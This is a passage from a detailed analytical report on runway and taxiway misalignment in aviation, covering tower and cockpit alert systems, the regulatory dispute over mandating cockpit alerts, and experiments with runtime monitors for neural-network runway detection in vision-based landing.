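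The FAA may instead have reviewed the alerts and counted only those it judged real. Neither Axios nor Epstein mentions a review or describes any of the eight alerts as false. The lower rate would fit the Seattle tests, which produced no false alarms. It would also mean that ATAP has avoided at least the needless-alarm part of the problem that worried the FAA in 2011.

False alerts can come from faulty data as well as from the alert's rules. *Surveillance Improvement Algorithms for Airport Surface Detection Equipment Model X (ASDE-X)* (Gertz, 2007) describes tests at Dallas/Fort Worth of runway status lights, red lights in the pavement that warn pilots of traffic. Errors in the ASDE-X data, including tracks of aircraft that did not exist, made the lights operate wrongly. ATAP relies on the same kind of track, so a false track heading for a taxiway could set off its alarm. The tests took place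 more than a decade before ATAP, and Gertz was proposing ways to correct the errors, so the tests don't show how often false alerts happen now.

Cockpit alerts are even harder to count. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation Report* (2024), which the FAA commissioned, noted that operators had fitted such varied equipment that there was no defined baseline of runway-safety technology on aircraft. Without knowing how many aircraft have an active taxiway alert, nobody can work out how often the alert sounds per flight or how many errors it misses. The committee said the industry must consider missed alerts, false alerts and the suppression of alerts. It also saw a clear need to deal with the volume and timing of alerts, but it gave no figures for any of these issues.

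A cockpit save may also leave no public record. If "Caution Taxiway" prompts a crew to go around at 200 ft, the controller sees an ordinary go-around unless the pilots explain it. The airline may learn the reason from the crew's report or the flight recorder, but neither normally reaches the public. The absence of published cockpit saves is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

### Misses without equipment

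The charter jet that lined up with a taxiway at Philadelphia on 10 August 2018 probably had no tower alert to protect it. At about 20:50, the Gulfstream IV, flying as PEGJET 19, was on a visual approach and was cleared to land on runway 35, but the crew aimed for taxiway E, 400 ft to the left, where four airliners stood. AIN's *GIV Aligns To Land on Taxiway, Narrowly Misses Airliner* (2018) reports that the pilot began a go-around about 500 ft from the end of the runway, and that the jet came within 200 ft of one of the airliners as it climbed over them. BloombergQuint's *Charter Jet Almost Hit Four Planes While Landing in Philadelphia* counted it among at least four similar cases since flight 759, 13 months earlier.

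Some of the runway's lights were out of service that evening. In its analysis, reproduced in Aviation Accident Summaries, the NTSB accepted that the reduced visual cues could have made the crew slower to recognise the error. But it concluded that the crew should have had enough cues, including the four aircraft ahead of them, to go around earlier. The probable cause statement in Aviation Safety Network (2018) cites the crew's misalignment with the taxiway and does not mention an alert.

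It is unclear from these accounts whether an alert sounded. Philadelphia was on the FAA's list of ATAP airports in November 2020, but Seattle had become the first airport with ATAP only three months before the incident, so Philadelphia probably did not have it yet. It is also unclear whether the Gulfstream had a cockpit taxiway alert.

ATAP might have made little difference at Philadelphia in any case. Its benefit would have depended almost entirely on which of the two alarm distances in the Seattle tests applied. The estimates here assume that the jet was flying at 140 knots and that the crew would have applied power 10 seconds after a tower alarm. An alarm 3,000 ft from the runway would then have led to a go-around about 640 ft from it, almost exactly where the pilot began one unaided. With an alarm 20 seconds from the runway, the go-around would have begun about 8 seconds earlier than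 it did. With a cockpit alert at a height of 250 ft and a 5-second response, it would have begun about 9 seconds earlier.

In a November 2020 letter, the FAA told Congress that there had been two similar wrong-surface alignments at San Francisco since flight 759, and that air traffic control had identified and corrected both. San Francisco was not on the letter's list of ATAP airports, so the controllers probably acted without a taxiway alarm, though the wider ASSC coverage or the extended centrelines on their displays may have helped them. The letter gives no dates, heights or distances and does not identify the surface in either case, so it is impossible to tell how close the aircraft came to landing.

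The FAA had also made the error itself less likely at San Francisco. When a runway there is closed at night, controllers must now assign every arrival a precision instrument approach, such as an ILS approach. The airport moved construction to later in the night, after most arrivals, and the tower delayed the hour when one controller may take over several jobs. The FAA reported no further event comparable to flight 759, but all of these changes came in the same period, so no single change can be credited.

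### Misses outside the rules

A tower's alert may be working but not cover the error a crew makes. On 18 December 2025, an Airbus A321neo of the Mexican airline Viva Aerobus was arriving at New York's John F. Kennedy airport (JFK) from Mexico City. According to Up in the Sky, a Dutch aviation news site, controllers had cleared it to land on runway 13L, but the crew lined up with 13R, where a Turkish Airlines Boeing 787 had clearance to take off. The controllers cancelled the 787's take-off clearance as soon as they noticed. The Viva crew went around at 700 ft and landed on the correct runway 17 minutes later.

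JFK has ATAP, which does not cover approaches to an open runway. The basic safety logic in ASDE-X might have sounded an alarm later, because two aircraft were about to use the same runway. ARV would have detected the error if JFK had it with the wrong-runway check, but it is unclear whether JFK did. Up in the Sky does not mention any alert, so the controllers may have noticed the error on their displays, through the window or because of an alarm.

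The crew's part is just as uncertain. An aircraft with Honeywell's routine call would have announced "Approaching One-Three-Right" as it descended through 750 ft, about four seconds before it reached 700 ft. If the Viva aircraft had this feature, the call and the controllers may have prompted the crew at nearly the same time. Someone compiling a list of saves could credit either, or neither if the pilots had already seen their mistake.

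The go-around came earlier than the one at Philadelphia. On a 3-degree path, an aircraft at 700 ft is about 2 nautical miles from the runway and almost a minute from touchdown. The controllers also kept the other aircraft from starting its take-off, which no cockpit alert in the Airbus could have done.

Four months later, in April 2026, a near miss at the same airport was a borderline case under the definition. Controllers had cleared Republic Airways flight 4464 to land on runway 31L while Jazz Aviation flight 554 was approaching the parallel runway 31R. The Republic aircraft flew through the approach path for 31L and continued towards that of 31R. According to CNN (2026), one controller told its pilots to correct immediately, and another told the Jazz crew to climb. Collision alarms sounded in both cockpits, both crews broke off their approaches, and both aircraft later landed safely. Flight-tracking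 data showed that at their closest they were about half a mile apart and within 350 ft of the same altitude.

The Republic crew overshot a turn, and CNN's account doesn't show that they meant to land on 31R or were ever steadily lined up with it. If JFK had ARV, it should not have alerted, because its rules require a stable track in the wrong zone. This requirement prevents nuisance alerts on turning aircraft, but it means that controllers and the collision alarm have to catch any danger during the turn.

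Unlike runway alerts, that alarm needs no runway map or clearance. The equipment in each aircraft picks up transponder signals from others nearby, estimates whether their paths will meet, and issues an instruction to climb or descend. Republic said that its pilots had complied with the onboard warning and gone around. The same alarm would not help an aircraft approaching an empty taxiway, and because it is designed for aircraft in flight, it offers little protection against hitting aircraft parked on the ground.

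Even as ARV expands, a tower without the wrong-runway check, like the one in the FAA's fact sheet, would get no ARV alert if another crew repeated Viva's mistake. The FAA's total of more than 260 facilities does not show how many lack that check.

### Late alerts

The clearest official account of an alarm that sounded late but still led to action concerns a runway conflict at Boston in 2023. A controller had cleared JetBlue flight 206 to land on runway 4R and told a business jet to line up and wait on runway 9, which crosses it. The NTSB found that the business jet's crew read the instruction back correctly but then began to take off. ASDE-X sounded an alarm, the controller told JetBlue to go around, and its crew did so when already over the runway. The aircraft were closest when the JetBlue flight was about 30 ft above the ground, near where the runways cross.

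Both aircraft had the correct runway, so the event was not a wrong-surface approach. It is useful here because investigators established the order of the alarm, the instruction and the go-around. The FAA's ATAP total would be much stronger evidence if the agency also reported that sequence for each case.

The alarm sounded late because the business jet was where the controller had told it to be until it started to roll, so there was no conflict for the software to predict. The same problem arises when an aircraft swings towards a taxiway in the last half-mile. In the FAA's example of an approach to taxiway E, the alarm left only 8 to 13 seconds at 140 knots. The FAA did not report how low the aircraft went.

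### Alerts without a response

None of the published accounts of ATAP or ARV describes an alert that a controller or crew heard and ignored, but such a case would be easy to miss. If the crew saw the error unaided and went around, the FAA would probably count the flight as a landing that the alert had helped prevent. If a controller dismissed a real alert as false and the aircraft landed on the taxiway, the landing would be recorded, but only an investigation would reveal whether the alarm had sounded. The FAA's 2023 statements don't report a taxiway landing at an ATAP airport since installation, but they don't rule one out.

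ATAP alerts are rare, which could affect how controllers respond. From 2018 to March 2023, ATAP made about 50 saves, or about one per airport for every two years of use. The eight alerts in early 2023 work out to about one a year at each airport, though eight are too few to show a rise. Controllers at a large tower work in shifts, so many may never have heard a real ATAP alert. They are unlikely to be tired of it, but they may need a moment to recognise what it means. The FAA's mandatory go-around rule should shorten that delay.

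## Estimates of benefit and the dispute over requiring cockpit alerts

There is no published count of the wrong-surface landings that cockpit alerts have prevented, so the argument over requiring them has relied on forecasts and expert judgement. Forecasts are weaker evidence than a replay or a log of alerts because they depend on assumptions, and the agencies involved have published few of theirs. But a forecast is the only way to estimate what would change if every aircraft had the equipment.

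### The NTSB's recommendations

After investigating flight 759, the NTSB made three recommendations to the FAA about alerts. Two apply to aircraft landing at the main airports in Class B and Class C airspace, the controlled zones around the busiest and next-busiest US airports.

- A-18-25: require a system that alerts pilots when they are not lined up with a runway.
- A-18-26: work with manufacturers on a system that alerts pilots when they are not lined up with the intended runway, and require it once the technology exists.
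- A-18-27: modify the tower surveillance systems, wherever they could detect a taxiway landing, to alert controllers.

The case for cockpit alerts rests on the failure of the crew's own checks. The NTSB attributed the error largely to expectation bias, the tendency to see what one expects to see. The second and third airliners on the taxiway had wingspans of about 200 ft, the width of runway 28R, so their wingtip lights partly resembled runway edge lights, and their flashing red beacons looked like approach lights. The captain probably also took his descent angle from the guidance lights beside 28R, which would have looked normal from the taxiway's approach path. According to the NTSB, the bias is automatic and hard to overcome once it takes hold. Training can help, but the crew had not yet taken Air Canada's new course on it.

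The instrument backup failed because the same two pilots had to set it up. Lynch reports in *NTSB Seeks Runway Alert Equipment on All Aircraft* that the board found safety would improve if aircraft had a source of position information in the cockpit "independent of, and dissimilar from" the ILS backup. A check against a runway map meets that description because it needs no radio frequency.

The simpler alert, A-18-25, would miss many errors. The NTSB report cites a Boeing 747 that landed at the wrong airport in Wichita in November 2013 and a Boeing 737 that did the same at Branson, Missouri, two months later. Both crews were lined up with a runway, so only an alert like the one in A-18-26 could have sounded. According to FAA data in the same report, parallel runways account for 75 percent of wrong-surface landings. If those were landings on the wrong parallel runway, the simpler alert could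 prevent at most the remaining quarter.

A cockpit alert would suit a case like the one at Pullman, Washington, in December 2017, when a Horizon Air turboprop landed at night on the parallel taxiway. The runway lights were out of service, and the crew took the taxiway's blue edge lights for dim white ones. The NTSB wanted the requirement to apply to aircraft, so an airliner equipped so that it could land at Seattle would also have the alert at a small airport like Pullman.

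### The FAA's forecast

In the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, Congress told the FAA to review the benefits and risks of requiring runway awareness and advisory systems in turbine-powered aircraft heavier than 19,000 lb. In its November 2020 reply, the FAA predicted that these systems, combined with "several other active safety recommendations", would reduce wrong-surface landings by 6 percent in commercial aviation and 7 percent in general aviation. It called the available advisory systems "extremely cost-prohibitive" and said they would have a significant financial impact on airlines and their passengers.

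The letter does not explain how the FAA calculated the percentages, identify the other measures, or give a separate figure for the alerts. If the other measures achieve anything, the alerts' share of the commercial reduction must be below 6 percent.

The percentages may have come from a panel's judgement. An FAA risk team finished a hazard analysis of wrong-surface events in February 2018 and made 20 recommendations, according to *Safety Spotlight* (2018), a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots. These recommendations could be the "active safety recommendations" mentioned in the 2020 letter.

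A similar FAA panel on runway incursions shows how such figures can arise. Foushee's *Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Response to Office of Inspector General* attaches that panel's October 2017 assessment. The panel, which included representatives of pilots' organisations such as AOPA, expected 5 percent fewer incursions of each main type, and 6 percent fewer caused by pilots taking off without clearance. For the 6 percent, it cited a planned publicity campaign and the good influence of earlier ones. It did not think the data allowed accurate estimates of likelihood, so it relied on its members' experience. The assessment covers only incursions, and it is evidence of the FAA's method but not of the source of the 2020 figures.

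Reductions this small would also be almost impossible to confirm. The FAA's counts include about 45 commercial wrong-surface events a year, so a 6 percent reduction would prevent fewer than three. Chance alone would move the yearly count up or down by about seven. The FAA would need more than 40 years of data from before the change, and as many from after it, to distinguish the reduction from chance.

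### Squaring 6 percent with the replay

The forecast looks low beside the replay of flight 759, in which the alert sounded early enough for a crew that responded within 10 seconds to clear the second airliner by a wide margin. However, the replay tested one approach by an aircraft assumed to have the alert. The forecast covers every wrong-surface landing by every aircraft. The reduction across the fleet is roughly

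c × g × r,

where c is the share of wrong-surface landings on which the alert would sound, g is the share of those flights that would gain the alert because of a mandate, and r is the share of crews that would go around in time. The replay shows that taxiway approaches like flight 759's are within c. It gives only a rough idea of r, since no pilots took part, and no information about g. The values in the table are invented, except that the 25 percent comes from the FAA data on parallel runways.

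| Alert | c | g | r | Reduction in wrong-surface landings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not lined up with a runway; some flights gain it | 25% | 40% | 60% | 6% |
| Not lined up with a runway; all flights gain it | 25% | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| Not lined up with the intended runway; all flights gain it | 80% | 100% | 80% | 64% |

As the first row shows, an alert could work well on the approaches it covers and still produce a fleet-wide reduction of 6 percent. For airliners, c could be higher than 25 percent, because most of the FAA's data comes from general aviation.

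The FAA may also have assumed a low g. It told Congress that 89 percent of US airlines, and 33 percent of charter and commuter operators, already had authorisation to use runway awareness and advisory systems. These are percentages of operators, so an airline with the system on a few aircraft counts the same as one with it on all of them. Honeywell later estimated that only 20 to 25 percent of the world's commercial aircraft had its runway functions. A forecaster who read 89 percent as the share of flights already protected would expect little benefit from a mandate.

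The figure would be even lower if the forecast included attempted landings, as the FAA's event totals do, because alerts do not reduce the number of attempts.

The 6 percent figure is therefore compatible with the replay, but it is a poor measure of the alert's benefit because it gives a landing on an empty parallel runway the same weight as a landing on four occupied airliners.

### Should light aircraft have to carry the alert?

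NTSB members disagreed about which aircraft the requirement should cover. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman and a former head of AOPA's safety institute, proposed limiting the finding to aircraft above 12,500 lb, according to Lynch. He said he had seen no data to support including light aircraft and asked for some. Jennifer Homendy, another member, replied that general aviation accounted for 85 percent of wrong-surface landings in FAA data, and that the 12,500 lb limit also needed supporting data. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the burden on industry should not concern the agency. Landsberg withdrew the proposal.

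Homendy's reply implies that general aviation has the most to gain from the alerts. In its column, AOPA cited the same 85 percent to argue against a mandate, which it said ignored the circumstances of most events. They happen in daylight, at smaller airports and with no other aircraft in the way. None had caused an accident, AOPA said, so preventing all of them would not change the accident rate. It warned that the two cockpit recommendations could affect tens of thousands of light aircraft and limit their access to some airports. It also noted that none of the FAA risk team's 20 recommendations called for mandatory equipment on general-aviation aircraft.

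Homendy's figure is a share of errors, while AOPA is concerned with harm. The FAA's risk team, which also considered harm, rated the risk from general-aviation events as moderate and from airline events as high. Most of the errors an alert could prevent would be in light aircraft, though airliners would probably account for most of the deaths it could prevent.

Basing the requirement on the airport would also leave out many of the light aircraft Homendy had in mind. According to FAA data in the NTSB report, 85 percent of wrong-surface landings were at airports whose towers the FAA classes as small or medium. A light aircraft that never lands at a main Class B or Class C airport would not need the equipment, even if its pilot often used a small airport with confusing parallel runways.

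AOPA's point about accidents is weaker than it sounds. AOPA lists 327 wrong-surface events in fiscal 2016, 371 in 2017 and 381 by July 2018, a total of 1,079. Even if none of them led to an accident, the true accident rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,079 events, by the rule used earlier for the Seattle tests, or about one accident a year at 380 events a year. Flight 759, which passed 10 to 20 ft above another airliner, is a better guide to the danger than the absence of accidents.

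AOPA has a stronger argument about light aircraft approaching an empty surface. It said that in many cases controllers noticed the error and let the pilot land, because a late go-around at low speed and a steep angle seemed more dangerous than landing on a clear surface. A cockpit alert at 250 ft might prompt the go-around those controllers chose to avoid. AOPA also objected that another cockpit system would make pilots look down more. That objection applies less to a spoken alert, but an alert based on the intended runway needs an up-to-date flight plan, which a pilot may have to retype during the approach.

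### What "cost-prohibitive" depends on

The FAA gave Congress no cost figure for the alerts. The cost varies greatly between aircraft because some need only a software activation and others need new equipment.

Whether cockpit alerts are too expensive depends on the losses they would prevent. The FAA requires the expected benefits of its own investments to at least equal the expected costs, according to Foushee. Applying that test to cockpit alerts requires estimating how likely a collision is and how much it would cost.

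Suppose, for illustration, that fitting 4,000 airliners costs $50,000 each, or $200 million, and that a collision between two full airliners would cost $2 billion. The mandate would pay for itself if it had a 1 in 10 chance of preventing one such collision during the equipment's life. If fitting 40,000 light aircraft costs $10,000 each, or $400 million, and a typical collision would cost $20 million, that mandate would have to prevent 20 collisions to break even. The alert could therefore be worth its cost in airliners but not in light aircraft, which supports a weight limit like the one Landsberg proposed.

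### The 2024 advisory report

In September 2023 the FAA asked an advisory group, the Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee, to recommend "how to require" cockpit alerts that reduce runway safety events. After discussions between the FAA and the committee's leaders, the revised task was to recommend technologies, and it no longer included the words "how to require".

The committee's Runway Safety Alerting Subgroup began work in January 2024 and delivered its report on 8 August. Of the 30 participants listed, ten worked for airlines. The others came from aircraft and avionics makers, including Boeing, Airbus and Honeywell, and from pilots' unions, industry associations, a research organisation and the FAA. Because of the short deadline, the subgroup focused on airlines and larger aircraft, and suggested that the FAA set up another group for general aviation.

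The subgroup recommended requiring newly built large airliners to have equipment that alerts the crew when the aircraft is lined up with something other than a runway, with the wrong surface, or with a runway that is too short. It left the requirement's start date open.

For existing airliners, it recommended only that the FAA and industry agree on a minimum capability. It urged airlines to install the functions where they could, or to switch them on where already installed. The members could not agree on whether to require this. The report says the NTSB and some members supported a mandate, but does not name those members or their opponents. It warns that some aircraft have such outdated avionics and so little service life left that installing the equipment may not make financial sense.

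The recommendation for new aircraft is also weaker than it looks, because the equipment would only have to "notify or alert" the crew, not meet the FAA's formal definition of an alert. A routine call such as "Approaching Two-Eight-Left" might therefore count as a warning that the aircraft is lined up with the wrong parallel runway, even though the pilots would have to notice the mismatch themselves.

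The subgroup disagreed with part of the FAA's 2020 position. The FAA had told Congress that nearly all US airlines already used runway awareness systems, such as apps on pilots' tablets. The subgroup supported using these apps for general awareness but judged them unsuitable for alerts, because a tablet is outside the pilot's main field of view and relies on uncertified GPS. It also proposed a better survey of which aircraft have the alerts, after which MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, could assess how well the technology addresses the causes of past events. Such a study could provide much of the reasoning that a figure like 6 percent lacks.

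### Where the recommendations stand

The committee's report lists the status of the NTSB's recommendations as of August 2024, including three newer ones, A-24-4 to A-24-6, about traffic on the runway.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB wants | Status in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A-18-25 | Cockpit alert when not lined up with a runway | Open |
| A-18-26 | Cockpit alert when not lined up with the intended runway | Open |
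| A-18-27 | Tower alert for taxiway landings | Recently closed |
| A-24-4 | Development of a cockpit alert for traffic on a runway or taxiway, or approaching to land | Open, unacceptable response |
| A-24-5 | That traffic alert in newly certificated airliner types | Open, unacceptable response |
| A-24-6 | That traffic alert in existing airliners | Open, unacceptable response |

The tower recommendation was easier for the FAA to carry out because it runs the tower systems and could add ATAP without imposing costs on airlines. The cockpit recommendations require a new rule. Lack of technology is no longer much of an obstacle to A-18-26. The committee described wrong-surface alerts as existing avionics, and Garmin's "Check Runway" already makes the comparison with the flight plan.

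The NTSB gives an "unacceptable" rating when the recipient of a recommendation disagrees with it or, in the NTSB's view, is acting too slowly. The FAA may therefore agree with a recommendation and still receive that rating. AIN reported in 2025 that the agency had agreed with all of the NTSB's 2024 recommendations but had yet to implement many of them.

In 2018, Congress only asked the FAA to review cockpit runway alerts. The US still did not require them in August 2024, when the committee was still asking the FAA to do so. By contrast, Congress has mandated cockpit voice recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, and AIN credits those mandates with the progress on installing them.

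### Europe's rule on runway overruns

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency requires a cockpit alert for a related hazard, the runway overrun, in which an aircraft fails to stop before the end of the runway. New large aircraft in commercial service must have a system that warns the crew when it predicts the aircraft can't stop in time. The Investigative Technologies Aviation Rulemaking Committee gives as examples the calls "Go Around" in the air and "Max Brakes – Max Reverse" on the ground.

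The rule was due to apply from 1 January 2025, but the agency proposed postponing it by 18 months. FlightGlobal (2026) gave the new date as 1 July 2026 and attributed the delay to supply-chain problems, certification difficulties, and aircraft types nearing the end of production. It also reported that some aircraft would need more time.

Overruns may be easier to regulate because they regularly damage aircraft. FlightGlobal cites a Buddha Air ATR 72 that overran the runway at Bhadrapur, Nepal, at the start of 2026. The aircraft was badly damaged, though nobody was seriously hurt. Regulators can use such accidents to estimate what a mandate would save, while the estimate for wrong-surface landings depends mostly on a collision that has not happened.

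The European rule covers only new aircraft, the same part of the fleet the US committee agreed on. If airlines replaced 4 percent of their aircraft each year, such a rule would take more than 12 years to reach half the fleet.

An overrun alert can also happen to catch some wrong-surface approaches. The Boeing 747 at Wichita landed on a runway half as long as the intended one, so an overrun system might have called for a go-around without detecting that the airport was wrong. Such a system would not help a crew lined up with the wrong one of two long parallel runways, because the aircraft could stop safely on either.

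## Experiments with monitors for learned runway detection

Airbus and others are developing vision-based landing, in which machine-learning software, usually a neural network, finds the runway in a camera image and a computer works out the aircraft's position from it. Like a pilot, this software could pick the wrong surface, so it needs a runtime monitor that checks its output in flight and can reject it. Two recent experiments measured how well such monitors work on runway images, but neither included an approach to a taxiway or to the wrong parallel runway.

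### From a camera image to a position

The network finds the runway in the image and marks fixed points on it, usually its four corners. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Airbus, describes how a computer then searches for the camera position and attitude (pitch, roll and heading) at which the corners would appear where the network marked them. The computer holds the surveyed position of each corner, just as the cockpit alerts hold a runway database. A runway W ft wide appears fW/d pixels wide from a distance of d ft, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, so its apparent size gives the distance. The slant of its edges gives the sideways position.

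If the inertial sensors supply the aircraft's attitude, the computer has to find only its position, and two runway corners can be enough. A filter then combines the result with GPS, the ILS, the inertial sensors and the radio altimeter, and weights each source according to its stated uncertainty. Klushyn and colleagues consider the camera a useful addition because it needs neither GPS, which can be jammed, nor ILS beams, which aircraft and vehicles on the ground can disturb.

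The computer cannot identify a runway from its four corners alone, so it has to know in advance which runway's stored corners to use. It then assumes that the marked corners belong to that runway. Approach images often show more than one runway. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026) used real images from 230 approaches at 95 airports for training. People had labelled an average of 1.49 runways per image, and as many as four.

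### A consistency test borrowed from satellite navigation

A GPS receiver solves for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its clock, so it needs four satellites. With a fifth it can check itself, because if no position fits all five signals, at least one signal must be wrong. Aviation calls this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). In August 2025, researchers from Stanford University and an Airbus company in California adapted it to runway images. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to give an uncertainty for each corner as well as a location. Each corner has a horizontal and a vertical coordinate, so four corners supply eight measurements for six unknowns. The two spare measurements make a check possible:

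1. The computer finds the position and attitude that best fit the four marked corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
2. It calculates where the stored corners would appear in the image from there.
3. For each of the eight coordinates, it divides the difference between the marked and calculated values (the residual) by the network's stated uncertainty and squares the result. The sum of the eight squares is the test statistic.

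If the network's errors are as large as it states and follow a normal distribution, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 8 − 6 = 2 degrees of freedom. Its average is then 2, and the chance that it exceeds a value x is e^(−x/2). A designer who accepts a false-alarm rate of a therefore sets the threshold at

x = −2 ln a,

which is 9.2 for one false alarm in 100 images and 23 for one in 100,000. A larger statistic means that no aircraft position explains the four corners well, and the system rejects them. The algorithm as printed in the paper has this comparison the wrong way round, and would reject good fits. The paper's text describes the rule correctly.

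The threshold matters because a camera system runs the test many times on each approach. The networks processed 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. An airliner at 140 knots takes 77 seconds to cover the last 3 nautical miles, enough time to process about 2,300 images at the lower rate. If errors in successive images were independent, a threshold of 9.2 would produce about 23 false alarms on every correct approach, and a threshold of 23 would produce about one false alarm in every 43 correct approaches.

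### What the residual test caught

Valentin and colleagues trained on 10,093 images and validated on 1,261 from LARD, a public set of runway images that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) built mostly from Google Earth satellite pictures. Their best network misplaced the runway corners by an average of 0.5 pixels, and the one they used for the monitoring tests by 0.8 pixels.

The stated uncertainties were close to the real errors but slightly too small, and the paper suggests raising them by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. Without that correction, the statistic would be too large by a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. At a threshold of 23, the false-alarm rate would then rise from 1 in 100,000 images to about 34 in 100,000, and a crew would get nearly one false alarm per approach instead of one every 43 approaches.

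The researchers tested the monitor with a type of error they call common. On one image, a network had placed the far end of the runway 184 m (604 ft) too close. They introduced the same error into every validation image and recalculated the statistic. It followed the chi-squared curve closely on the unaltered images and was clearly higher on the altered ones. They published these results as a plot, with no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate.

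The experiment tried only one artificial error, a misplaced far end of the runway, and showed that the test can catch it. It did not test whether the monitor can catch an approach to the wrong surface. The network never had to choose a surface, because each image was cropped to a small square known to contain the correct runway. The images were also split at random, so the network probably trained on other pictures of the same runways it was validated on, which tends to inflate its measured accuracy.

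According to the paper, the test weakens as the errors of the four corners become more alike, and if the errors are perfectly correlated, the corners can fit perfectly and the fault is undetectable. Marking a neighbouring runway produces errors of this kind because it moves all four corners together.

### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, compared monitors that work in other ways. The authors come from the French avionics company Thales and several research institutes. They sort monitors by the problem each is meant to detect:

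- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft is in the conditions for which engineers designed the system. It uses fixed rules and often data from other sensors, such as GPS.
- An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the image differs from the images used in training. It looks at the image before the network processes it.
- An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the network has made a mistake. It examines the network's internal values or its output.

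By this scheme, the residual test is an OMS monitor, since it examines the network's output.

The ODD monitor in the experiment checked only the aircraft's position and attitude relative to the runway. Its limits, taken from LARD, define a cone around the normal approach path, with angles measured from the aiming point about 1,000 ft past the threshold.

| Quantity | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
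| Descent path | 2.2 to 3.8 degrees |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | 4 degrees either side |
| Roll | 10 degrees either side |
| Pitch | 8 degrees nose-down to level |
| Heading relative to the runway | 10 degrees either side |

The operating domain also requires clear daylight, standard runway markings and a fully visible runway, but LARD's synthetic images have no weather data, so the monitor could not check the weather. Most wrong-surface landings happen in clear daylight, but the daylight requirement would exclude a night approach like flight 759's.

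The OOD monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edge detail and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected the image if any of the four was extreme compared with the training images. During training, the OMS monitor recorded the values in the network's last internal layer for correct detections and enclosed them in a set of boxes. In use, it rejected any detection whose values fell outside the boxes.

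### How many errors the monitors caught

Dario and colleagues trained YOLOv5-n, a small and fast object detector, on LARD's synthetic images. They removed the 36 percent of training images that lay outside the approach cone, and split the data between training and validation by runway, because a random split would have put images of the same runway in both sets. They then tested the detector on 2,212 images of 79 runways that were not in its training data.

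The detector had to draw a box around the runway. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least 70 percent of the area the two covered together. An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or drew any incorrect box, and 20.2 percent of images were wrong. The table converts the paper's figures into shares of the wrong and correct images. Its last column shows how often the system would still be wrong on the images the monitors accepted.

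| Monitor | Wrong images it rejected | Correct images it rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, and each caught some that the others missed, so the authors emphasise that they complement each other. But the combination rejected 41 percent of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. Alone, the ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better than chance, while the OMS monitor did about twice as well as chance. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two left the error rate on accepted images practically unchanged.

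The ODD monitor was not built to meet this standard. It is meant to keep the system within conditions that engineers have tested, and the detector may well work outside them. A real system would also process thousands of images on one approach and could ignore a few isolated rejections. Even so, the paper concludes that these monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

A second experiment tested the OOD and OMS monitors on the same 2,212 images after damaging them with five effects at three strengths each. The ODD monitor could not have detected the damage, since the recorded positions had not changed. The table shows five of the 15 cases.

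| Damage to the image | Wrong images | OOD: wrong / correct images rejected | OMS: wrong / correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Light noise | 32% | 100% / nearly 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The OOD monitor caught every error in noisy images by rejecting nearly every noisy image. The paper calls this acceptable because such damage is rare. Frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about as many blurred images as clean ones. The OMS monitor, which depends on the same network that the damage impairs, missed most errors.

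### Did the tests include other surfaces?

The second experiment did not test approaches to the wrong surface either. Each test image had exactly one labelled runway, the one the aircraft was approaching. The operating domain also requires the aircraft to be inside the approach cone of only one runway, though Ducoffe and colleagues explain that other runways may be visible.

This rule removes many views of close parallel runways. The cone extends 4 degrees to either side, so an aircraft lined up with one of two runways 700 ft apart is also inside the other's cone until it is about 10,000 ft from the aiming point. Views from farther away are outside the operating domain, although a vision system would have the most time to correct a wrong choice there.

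Some of the detector's errors may have been well-drawn boxes around a neighbouring runway or a taxiway, which the scoring would have counted as wrong because each image had only one labelled runway. The paper does not separate these from badly drawn boxes around the right runway, so its results do not show how often the detector boxed another surface or how many of those boxes the monitors rejected.

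### Why a parallel runway passes the shape check

The residual test checks whether the marked corners could be a view of a runway with the stored shape. Suppose the cleared runway is 200 ft wide and 10,000 ft long, and a parallel runway of the same size lies 700 ft to its left, with the thresholds level. The aircraft has mistakenly lined up with the left runway and is one nautical mile from the threshold and 370 ft high. Its camera has a focal length of 7,353 pixels, like the one simulated in a follow-up to the first experiment, *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026). The near end of the left runway then appears 242 pixels wide and the far end 91 pixels.

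The picture would be exactly the same from an aircraft at the same height and distance on the cleared runway's centreline. The computer has only the cleared runway's corners, so it calculates that position with a perfect fit. It reports that the aircraft is on the correct centreline when it is 700 ft to the left. An autopilot following this position would continue to the wrong runway with every indication centred.

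The same error can also direct a correct approach to the wrong runway. If the aircraft is lined up with the cleared runway and the network marks the runway to its left, the computer reports that the aircraft is 700 ft too far right, and the guidance would then steer it left.

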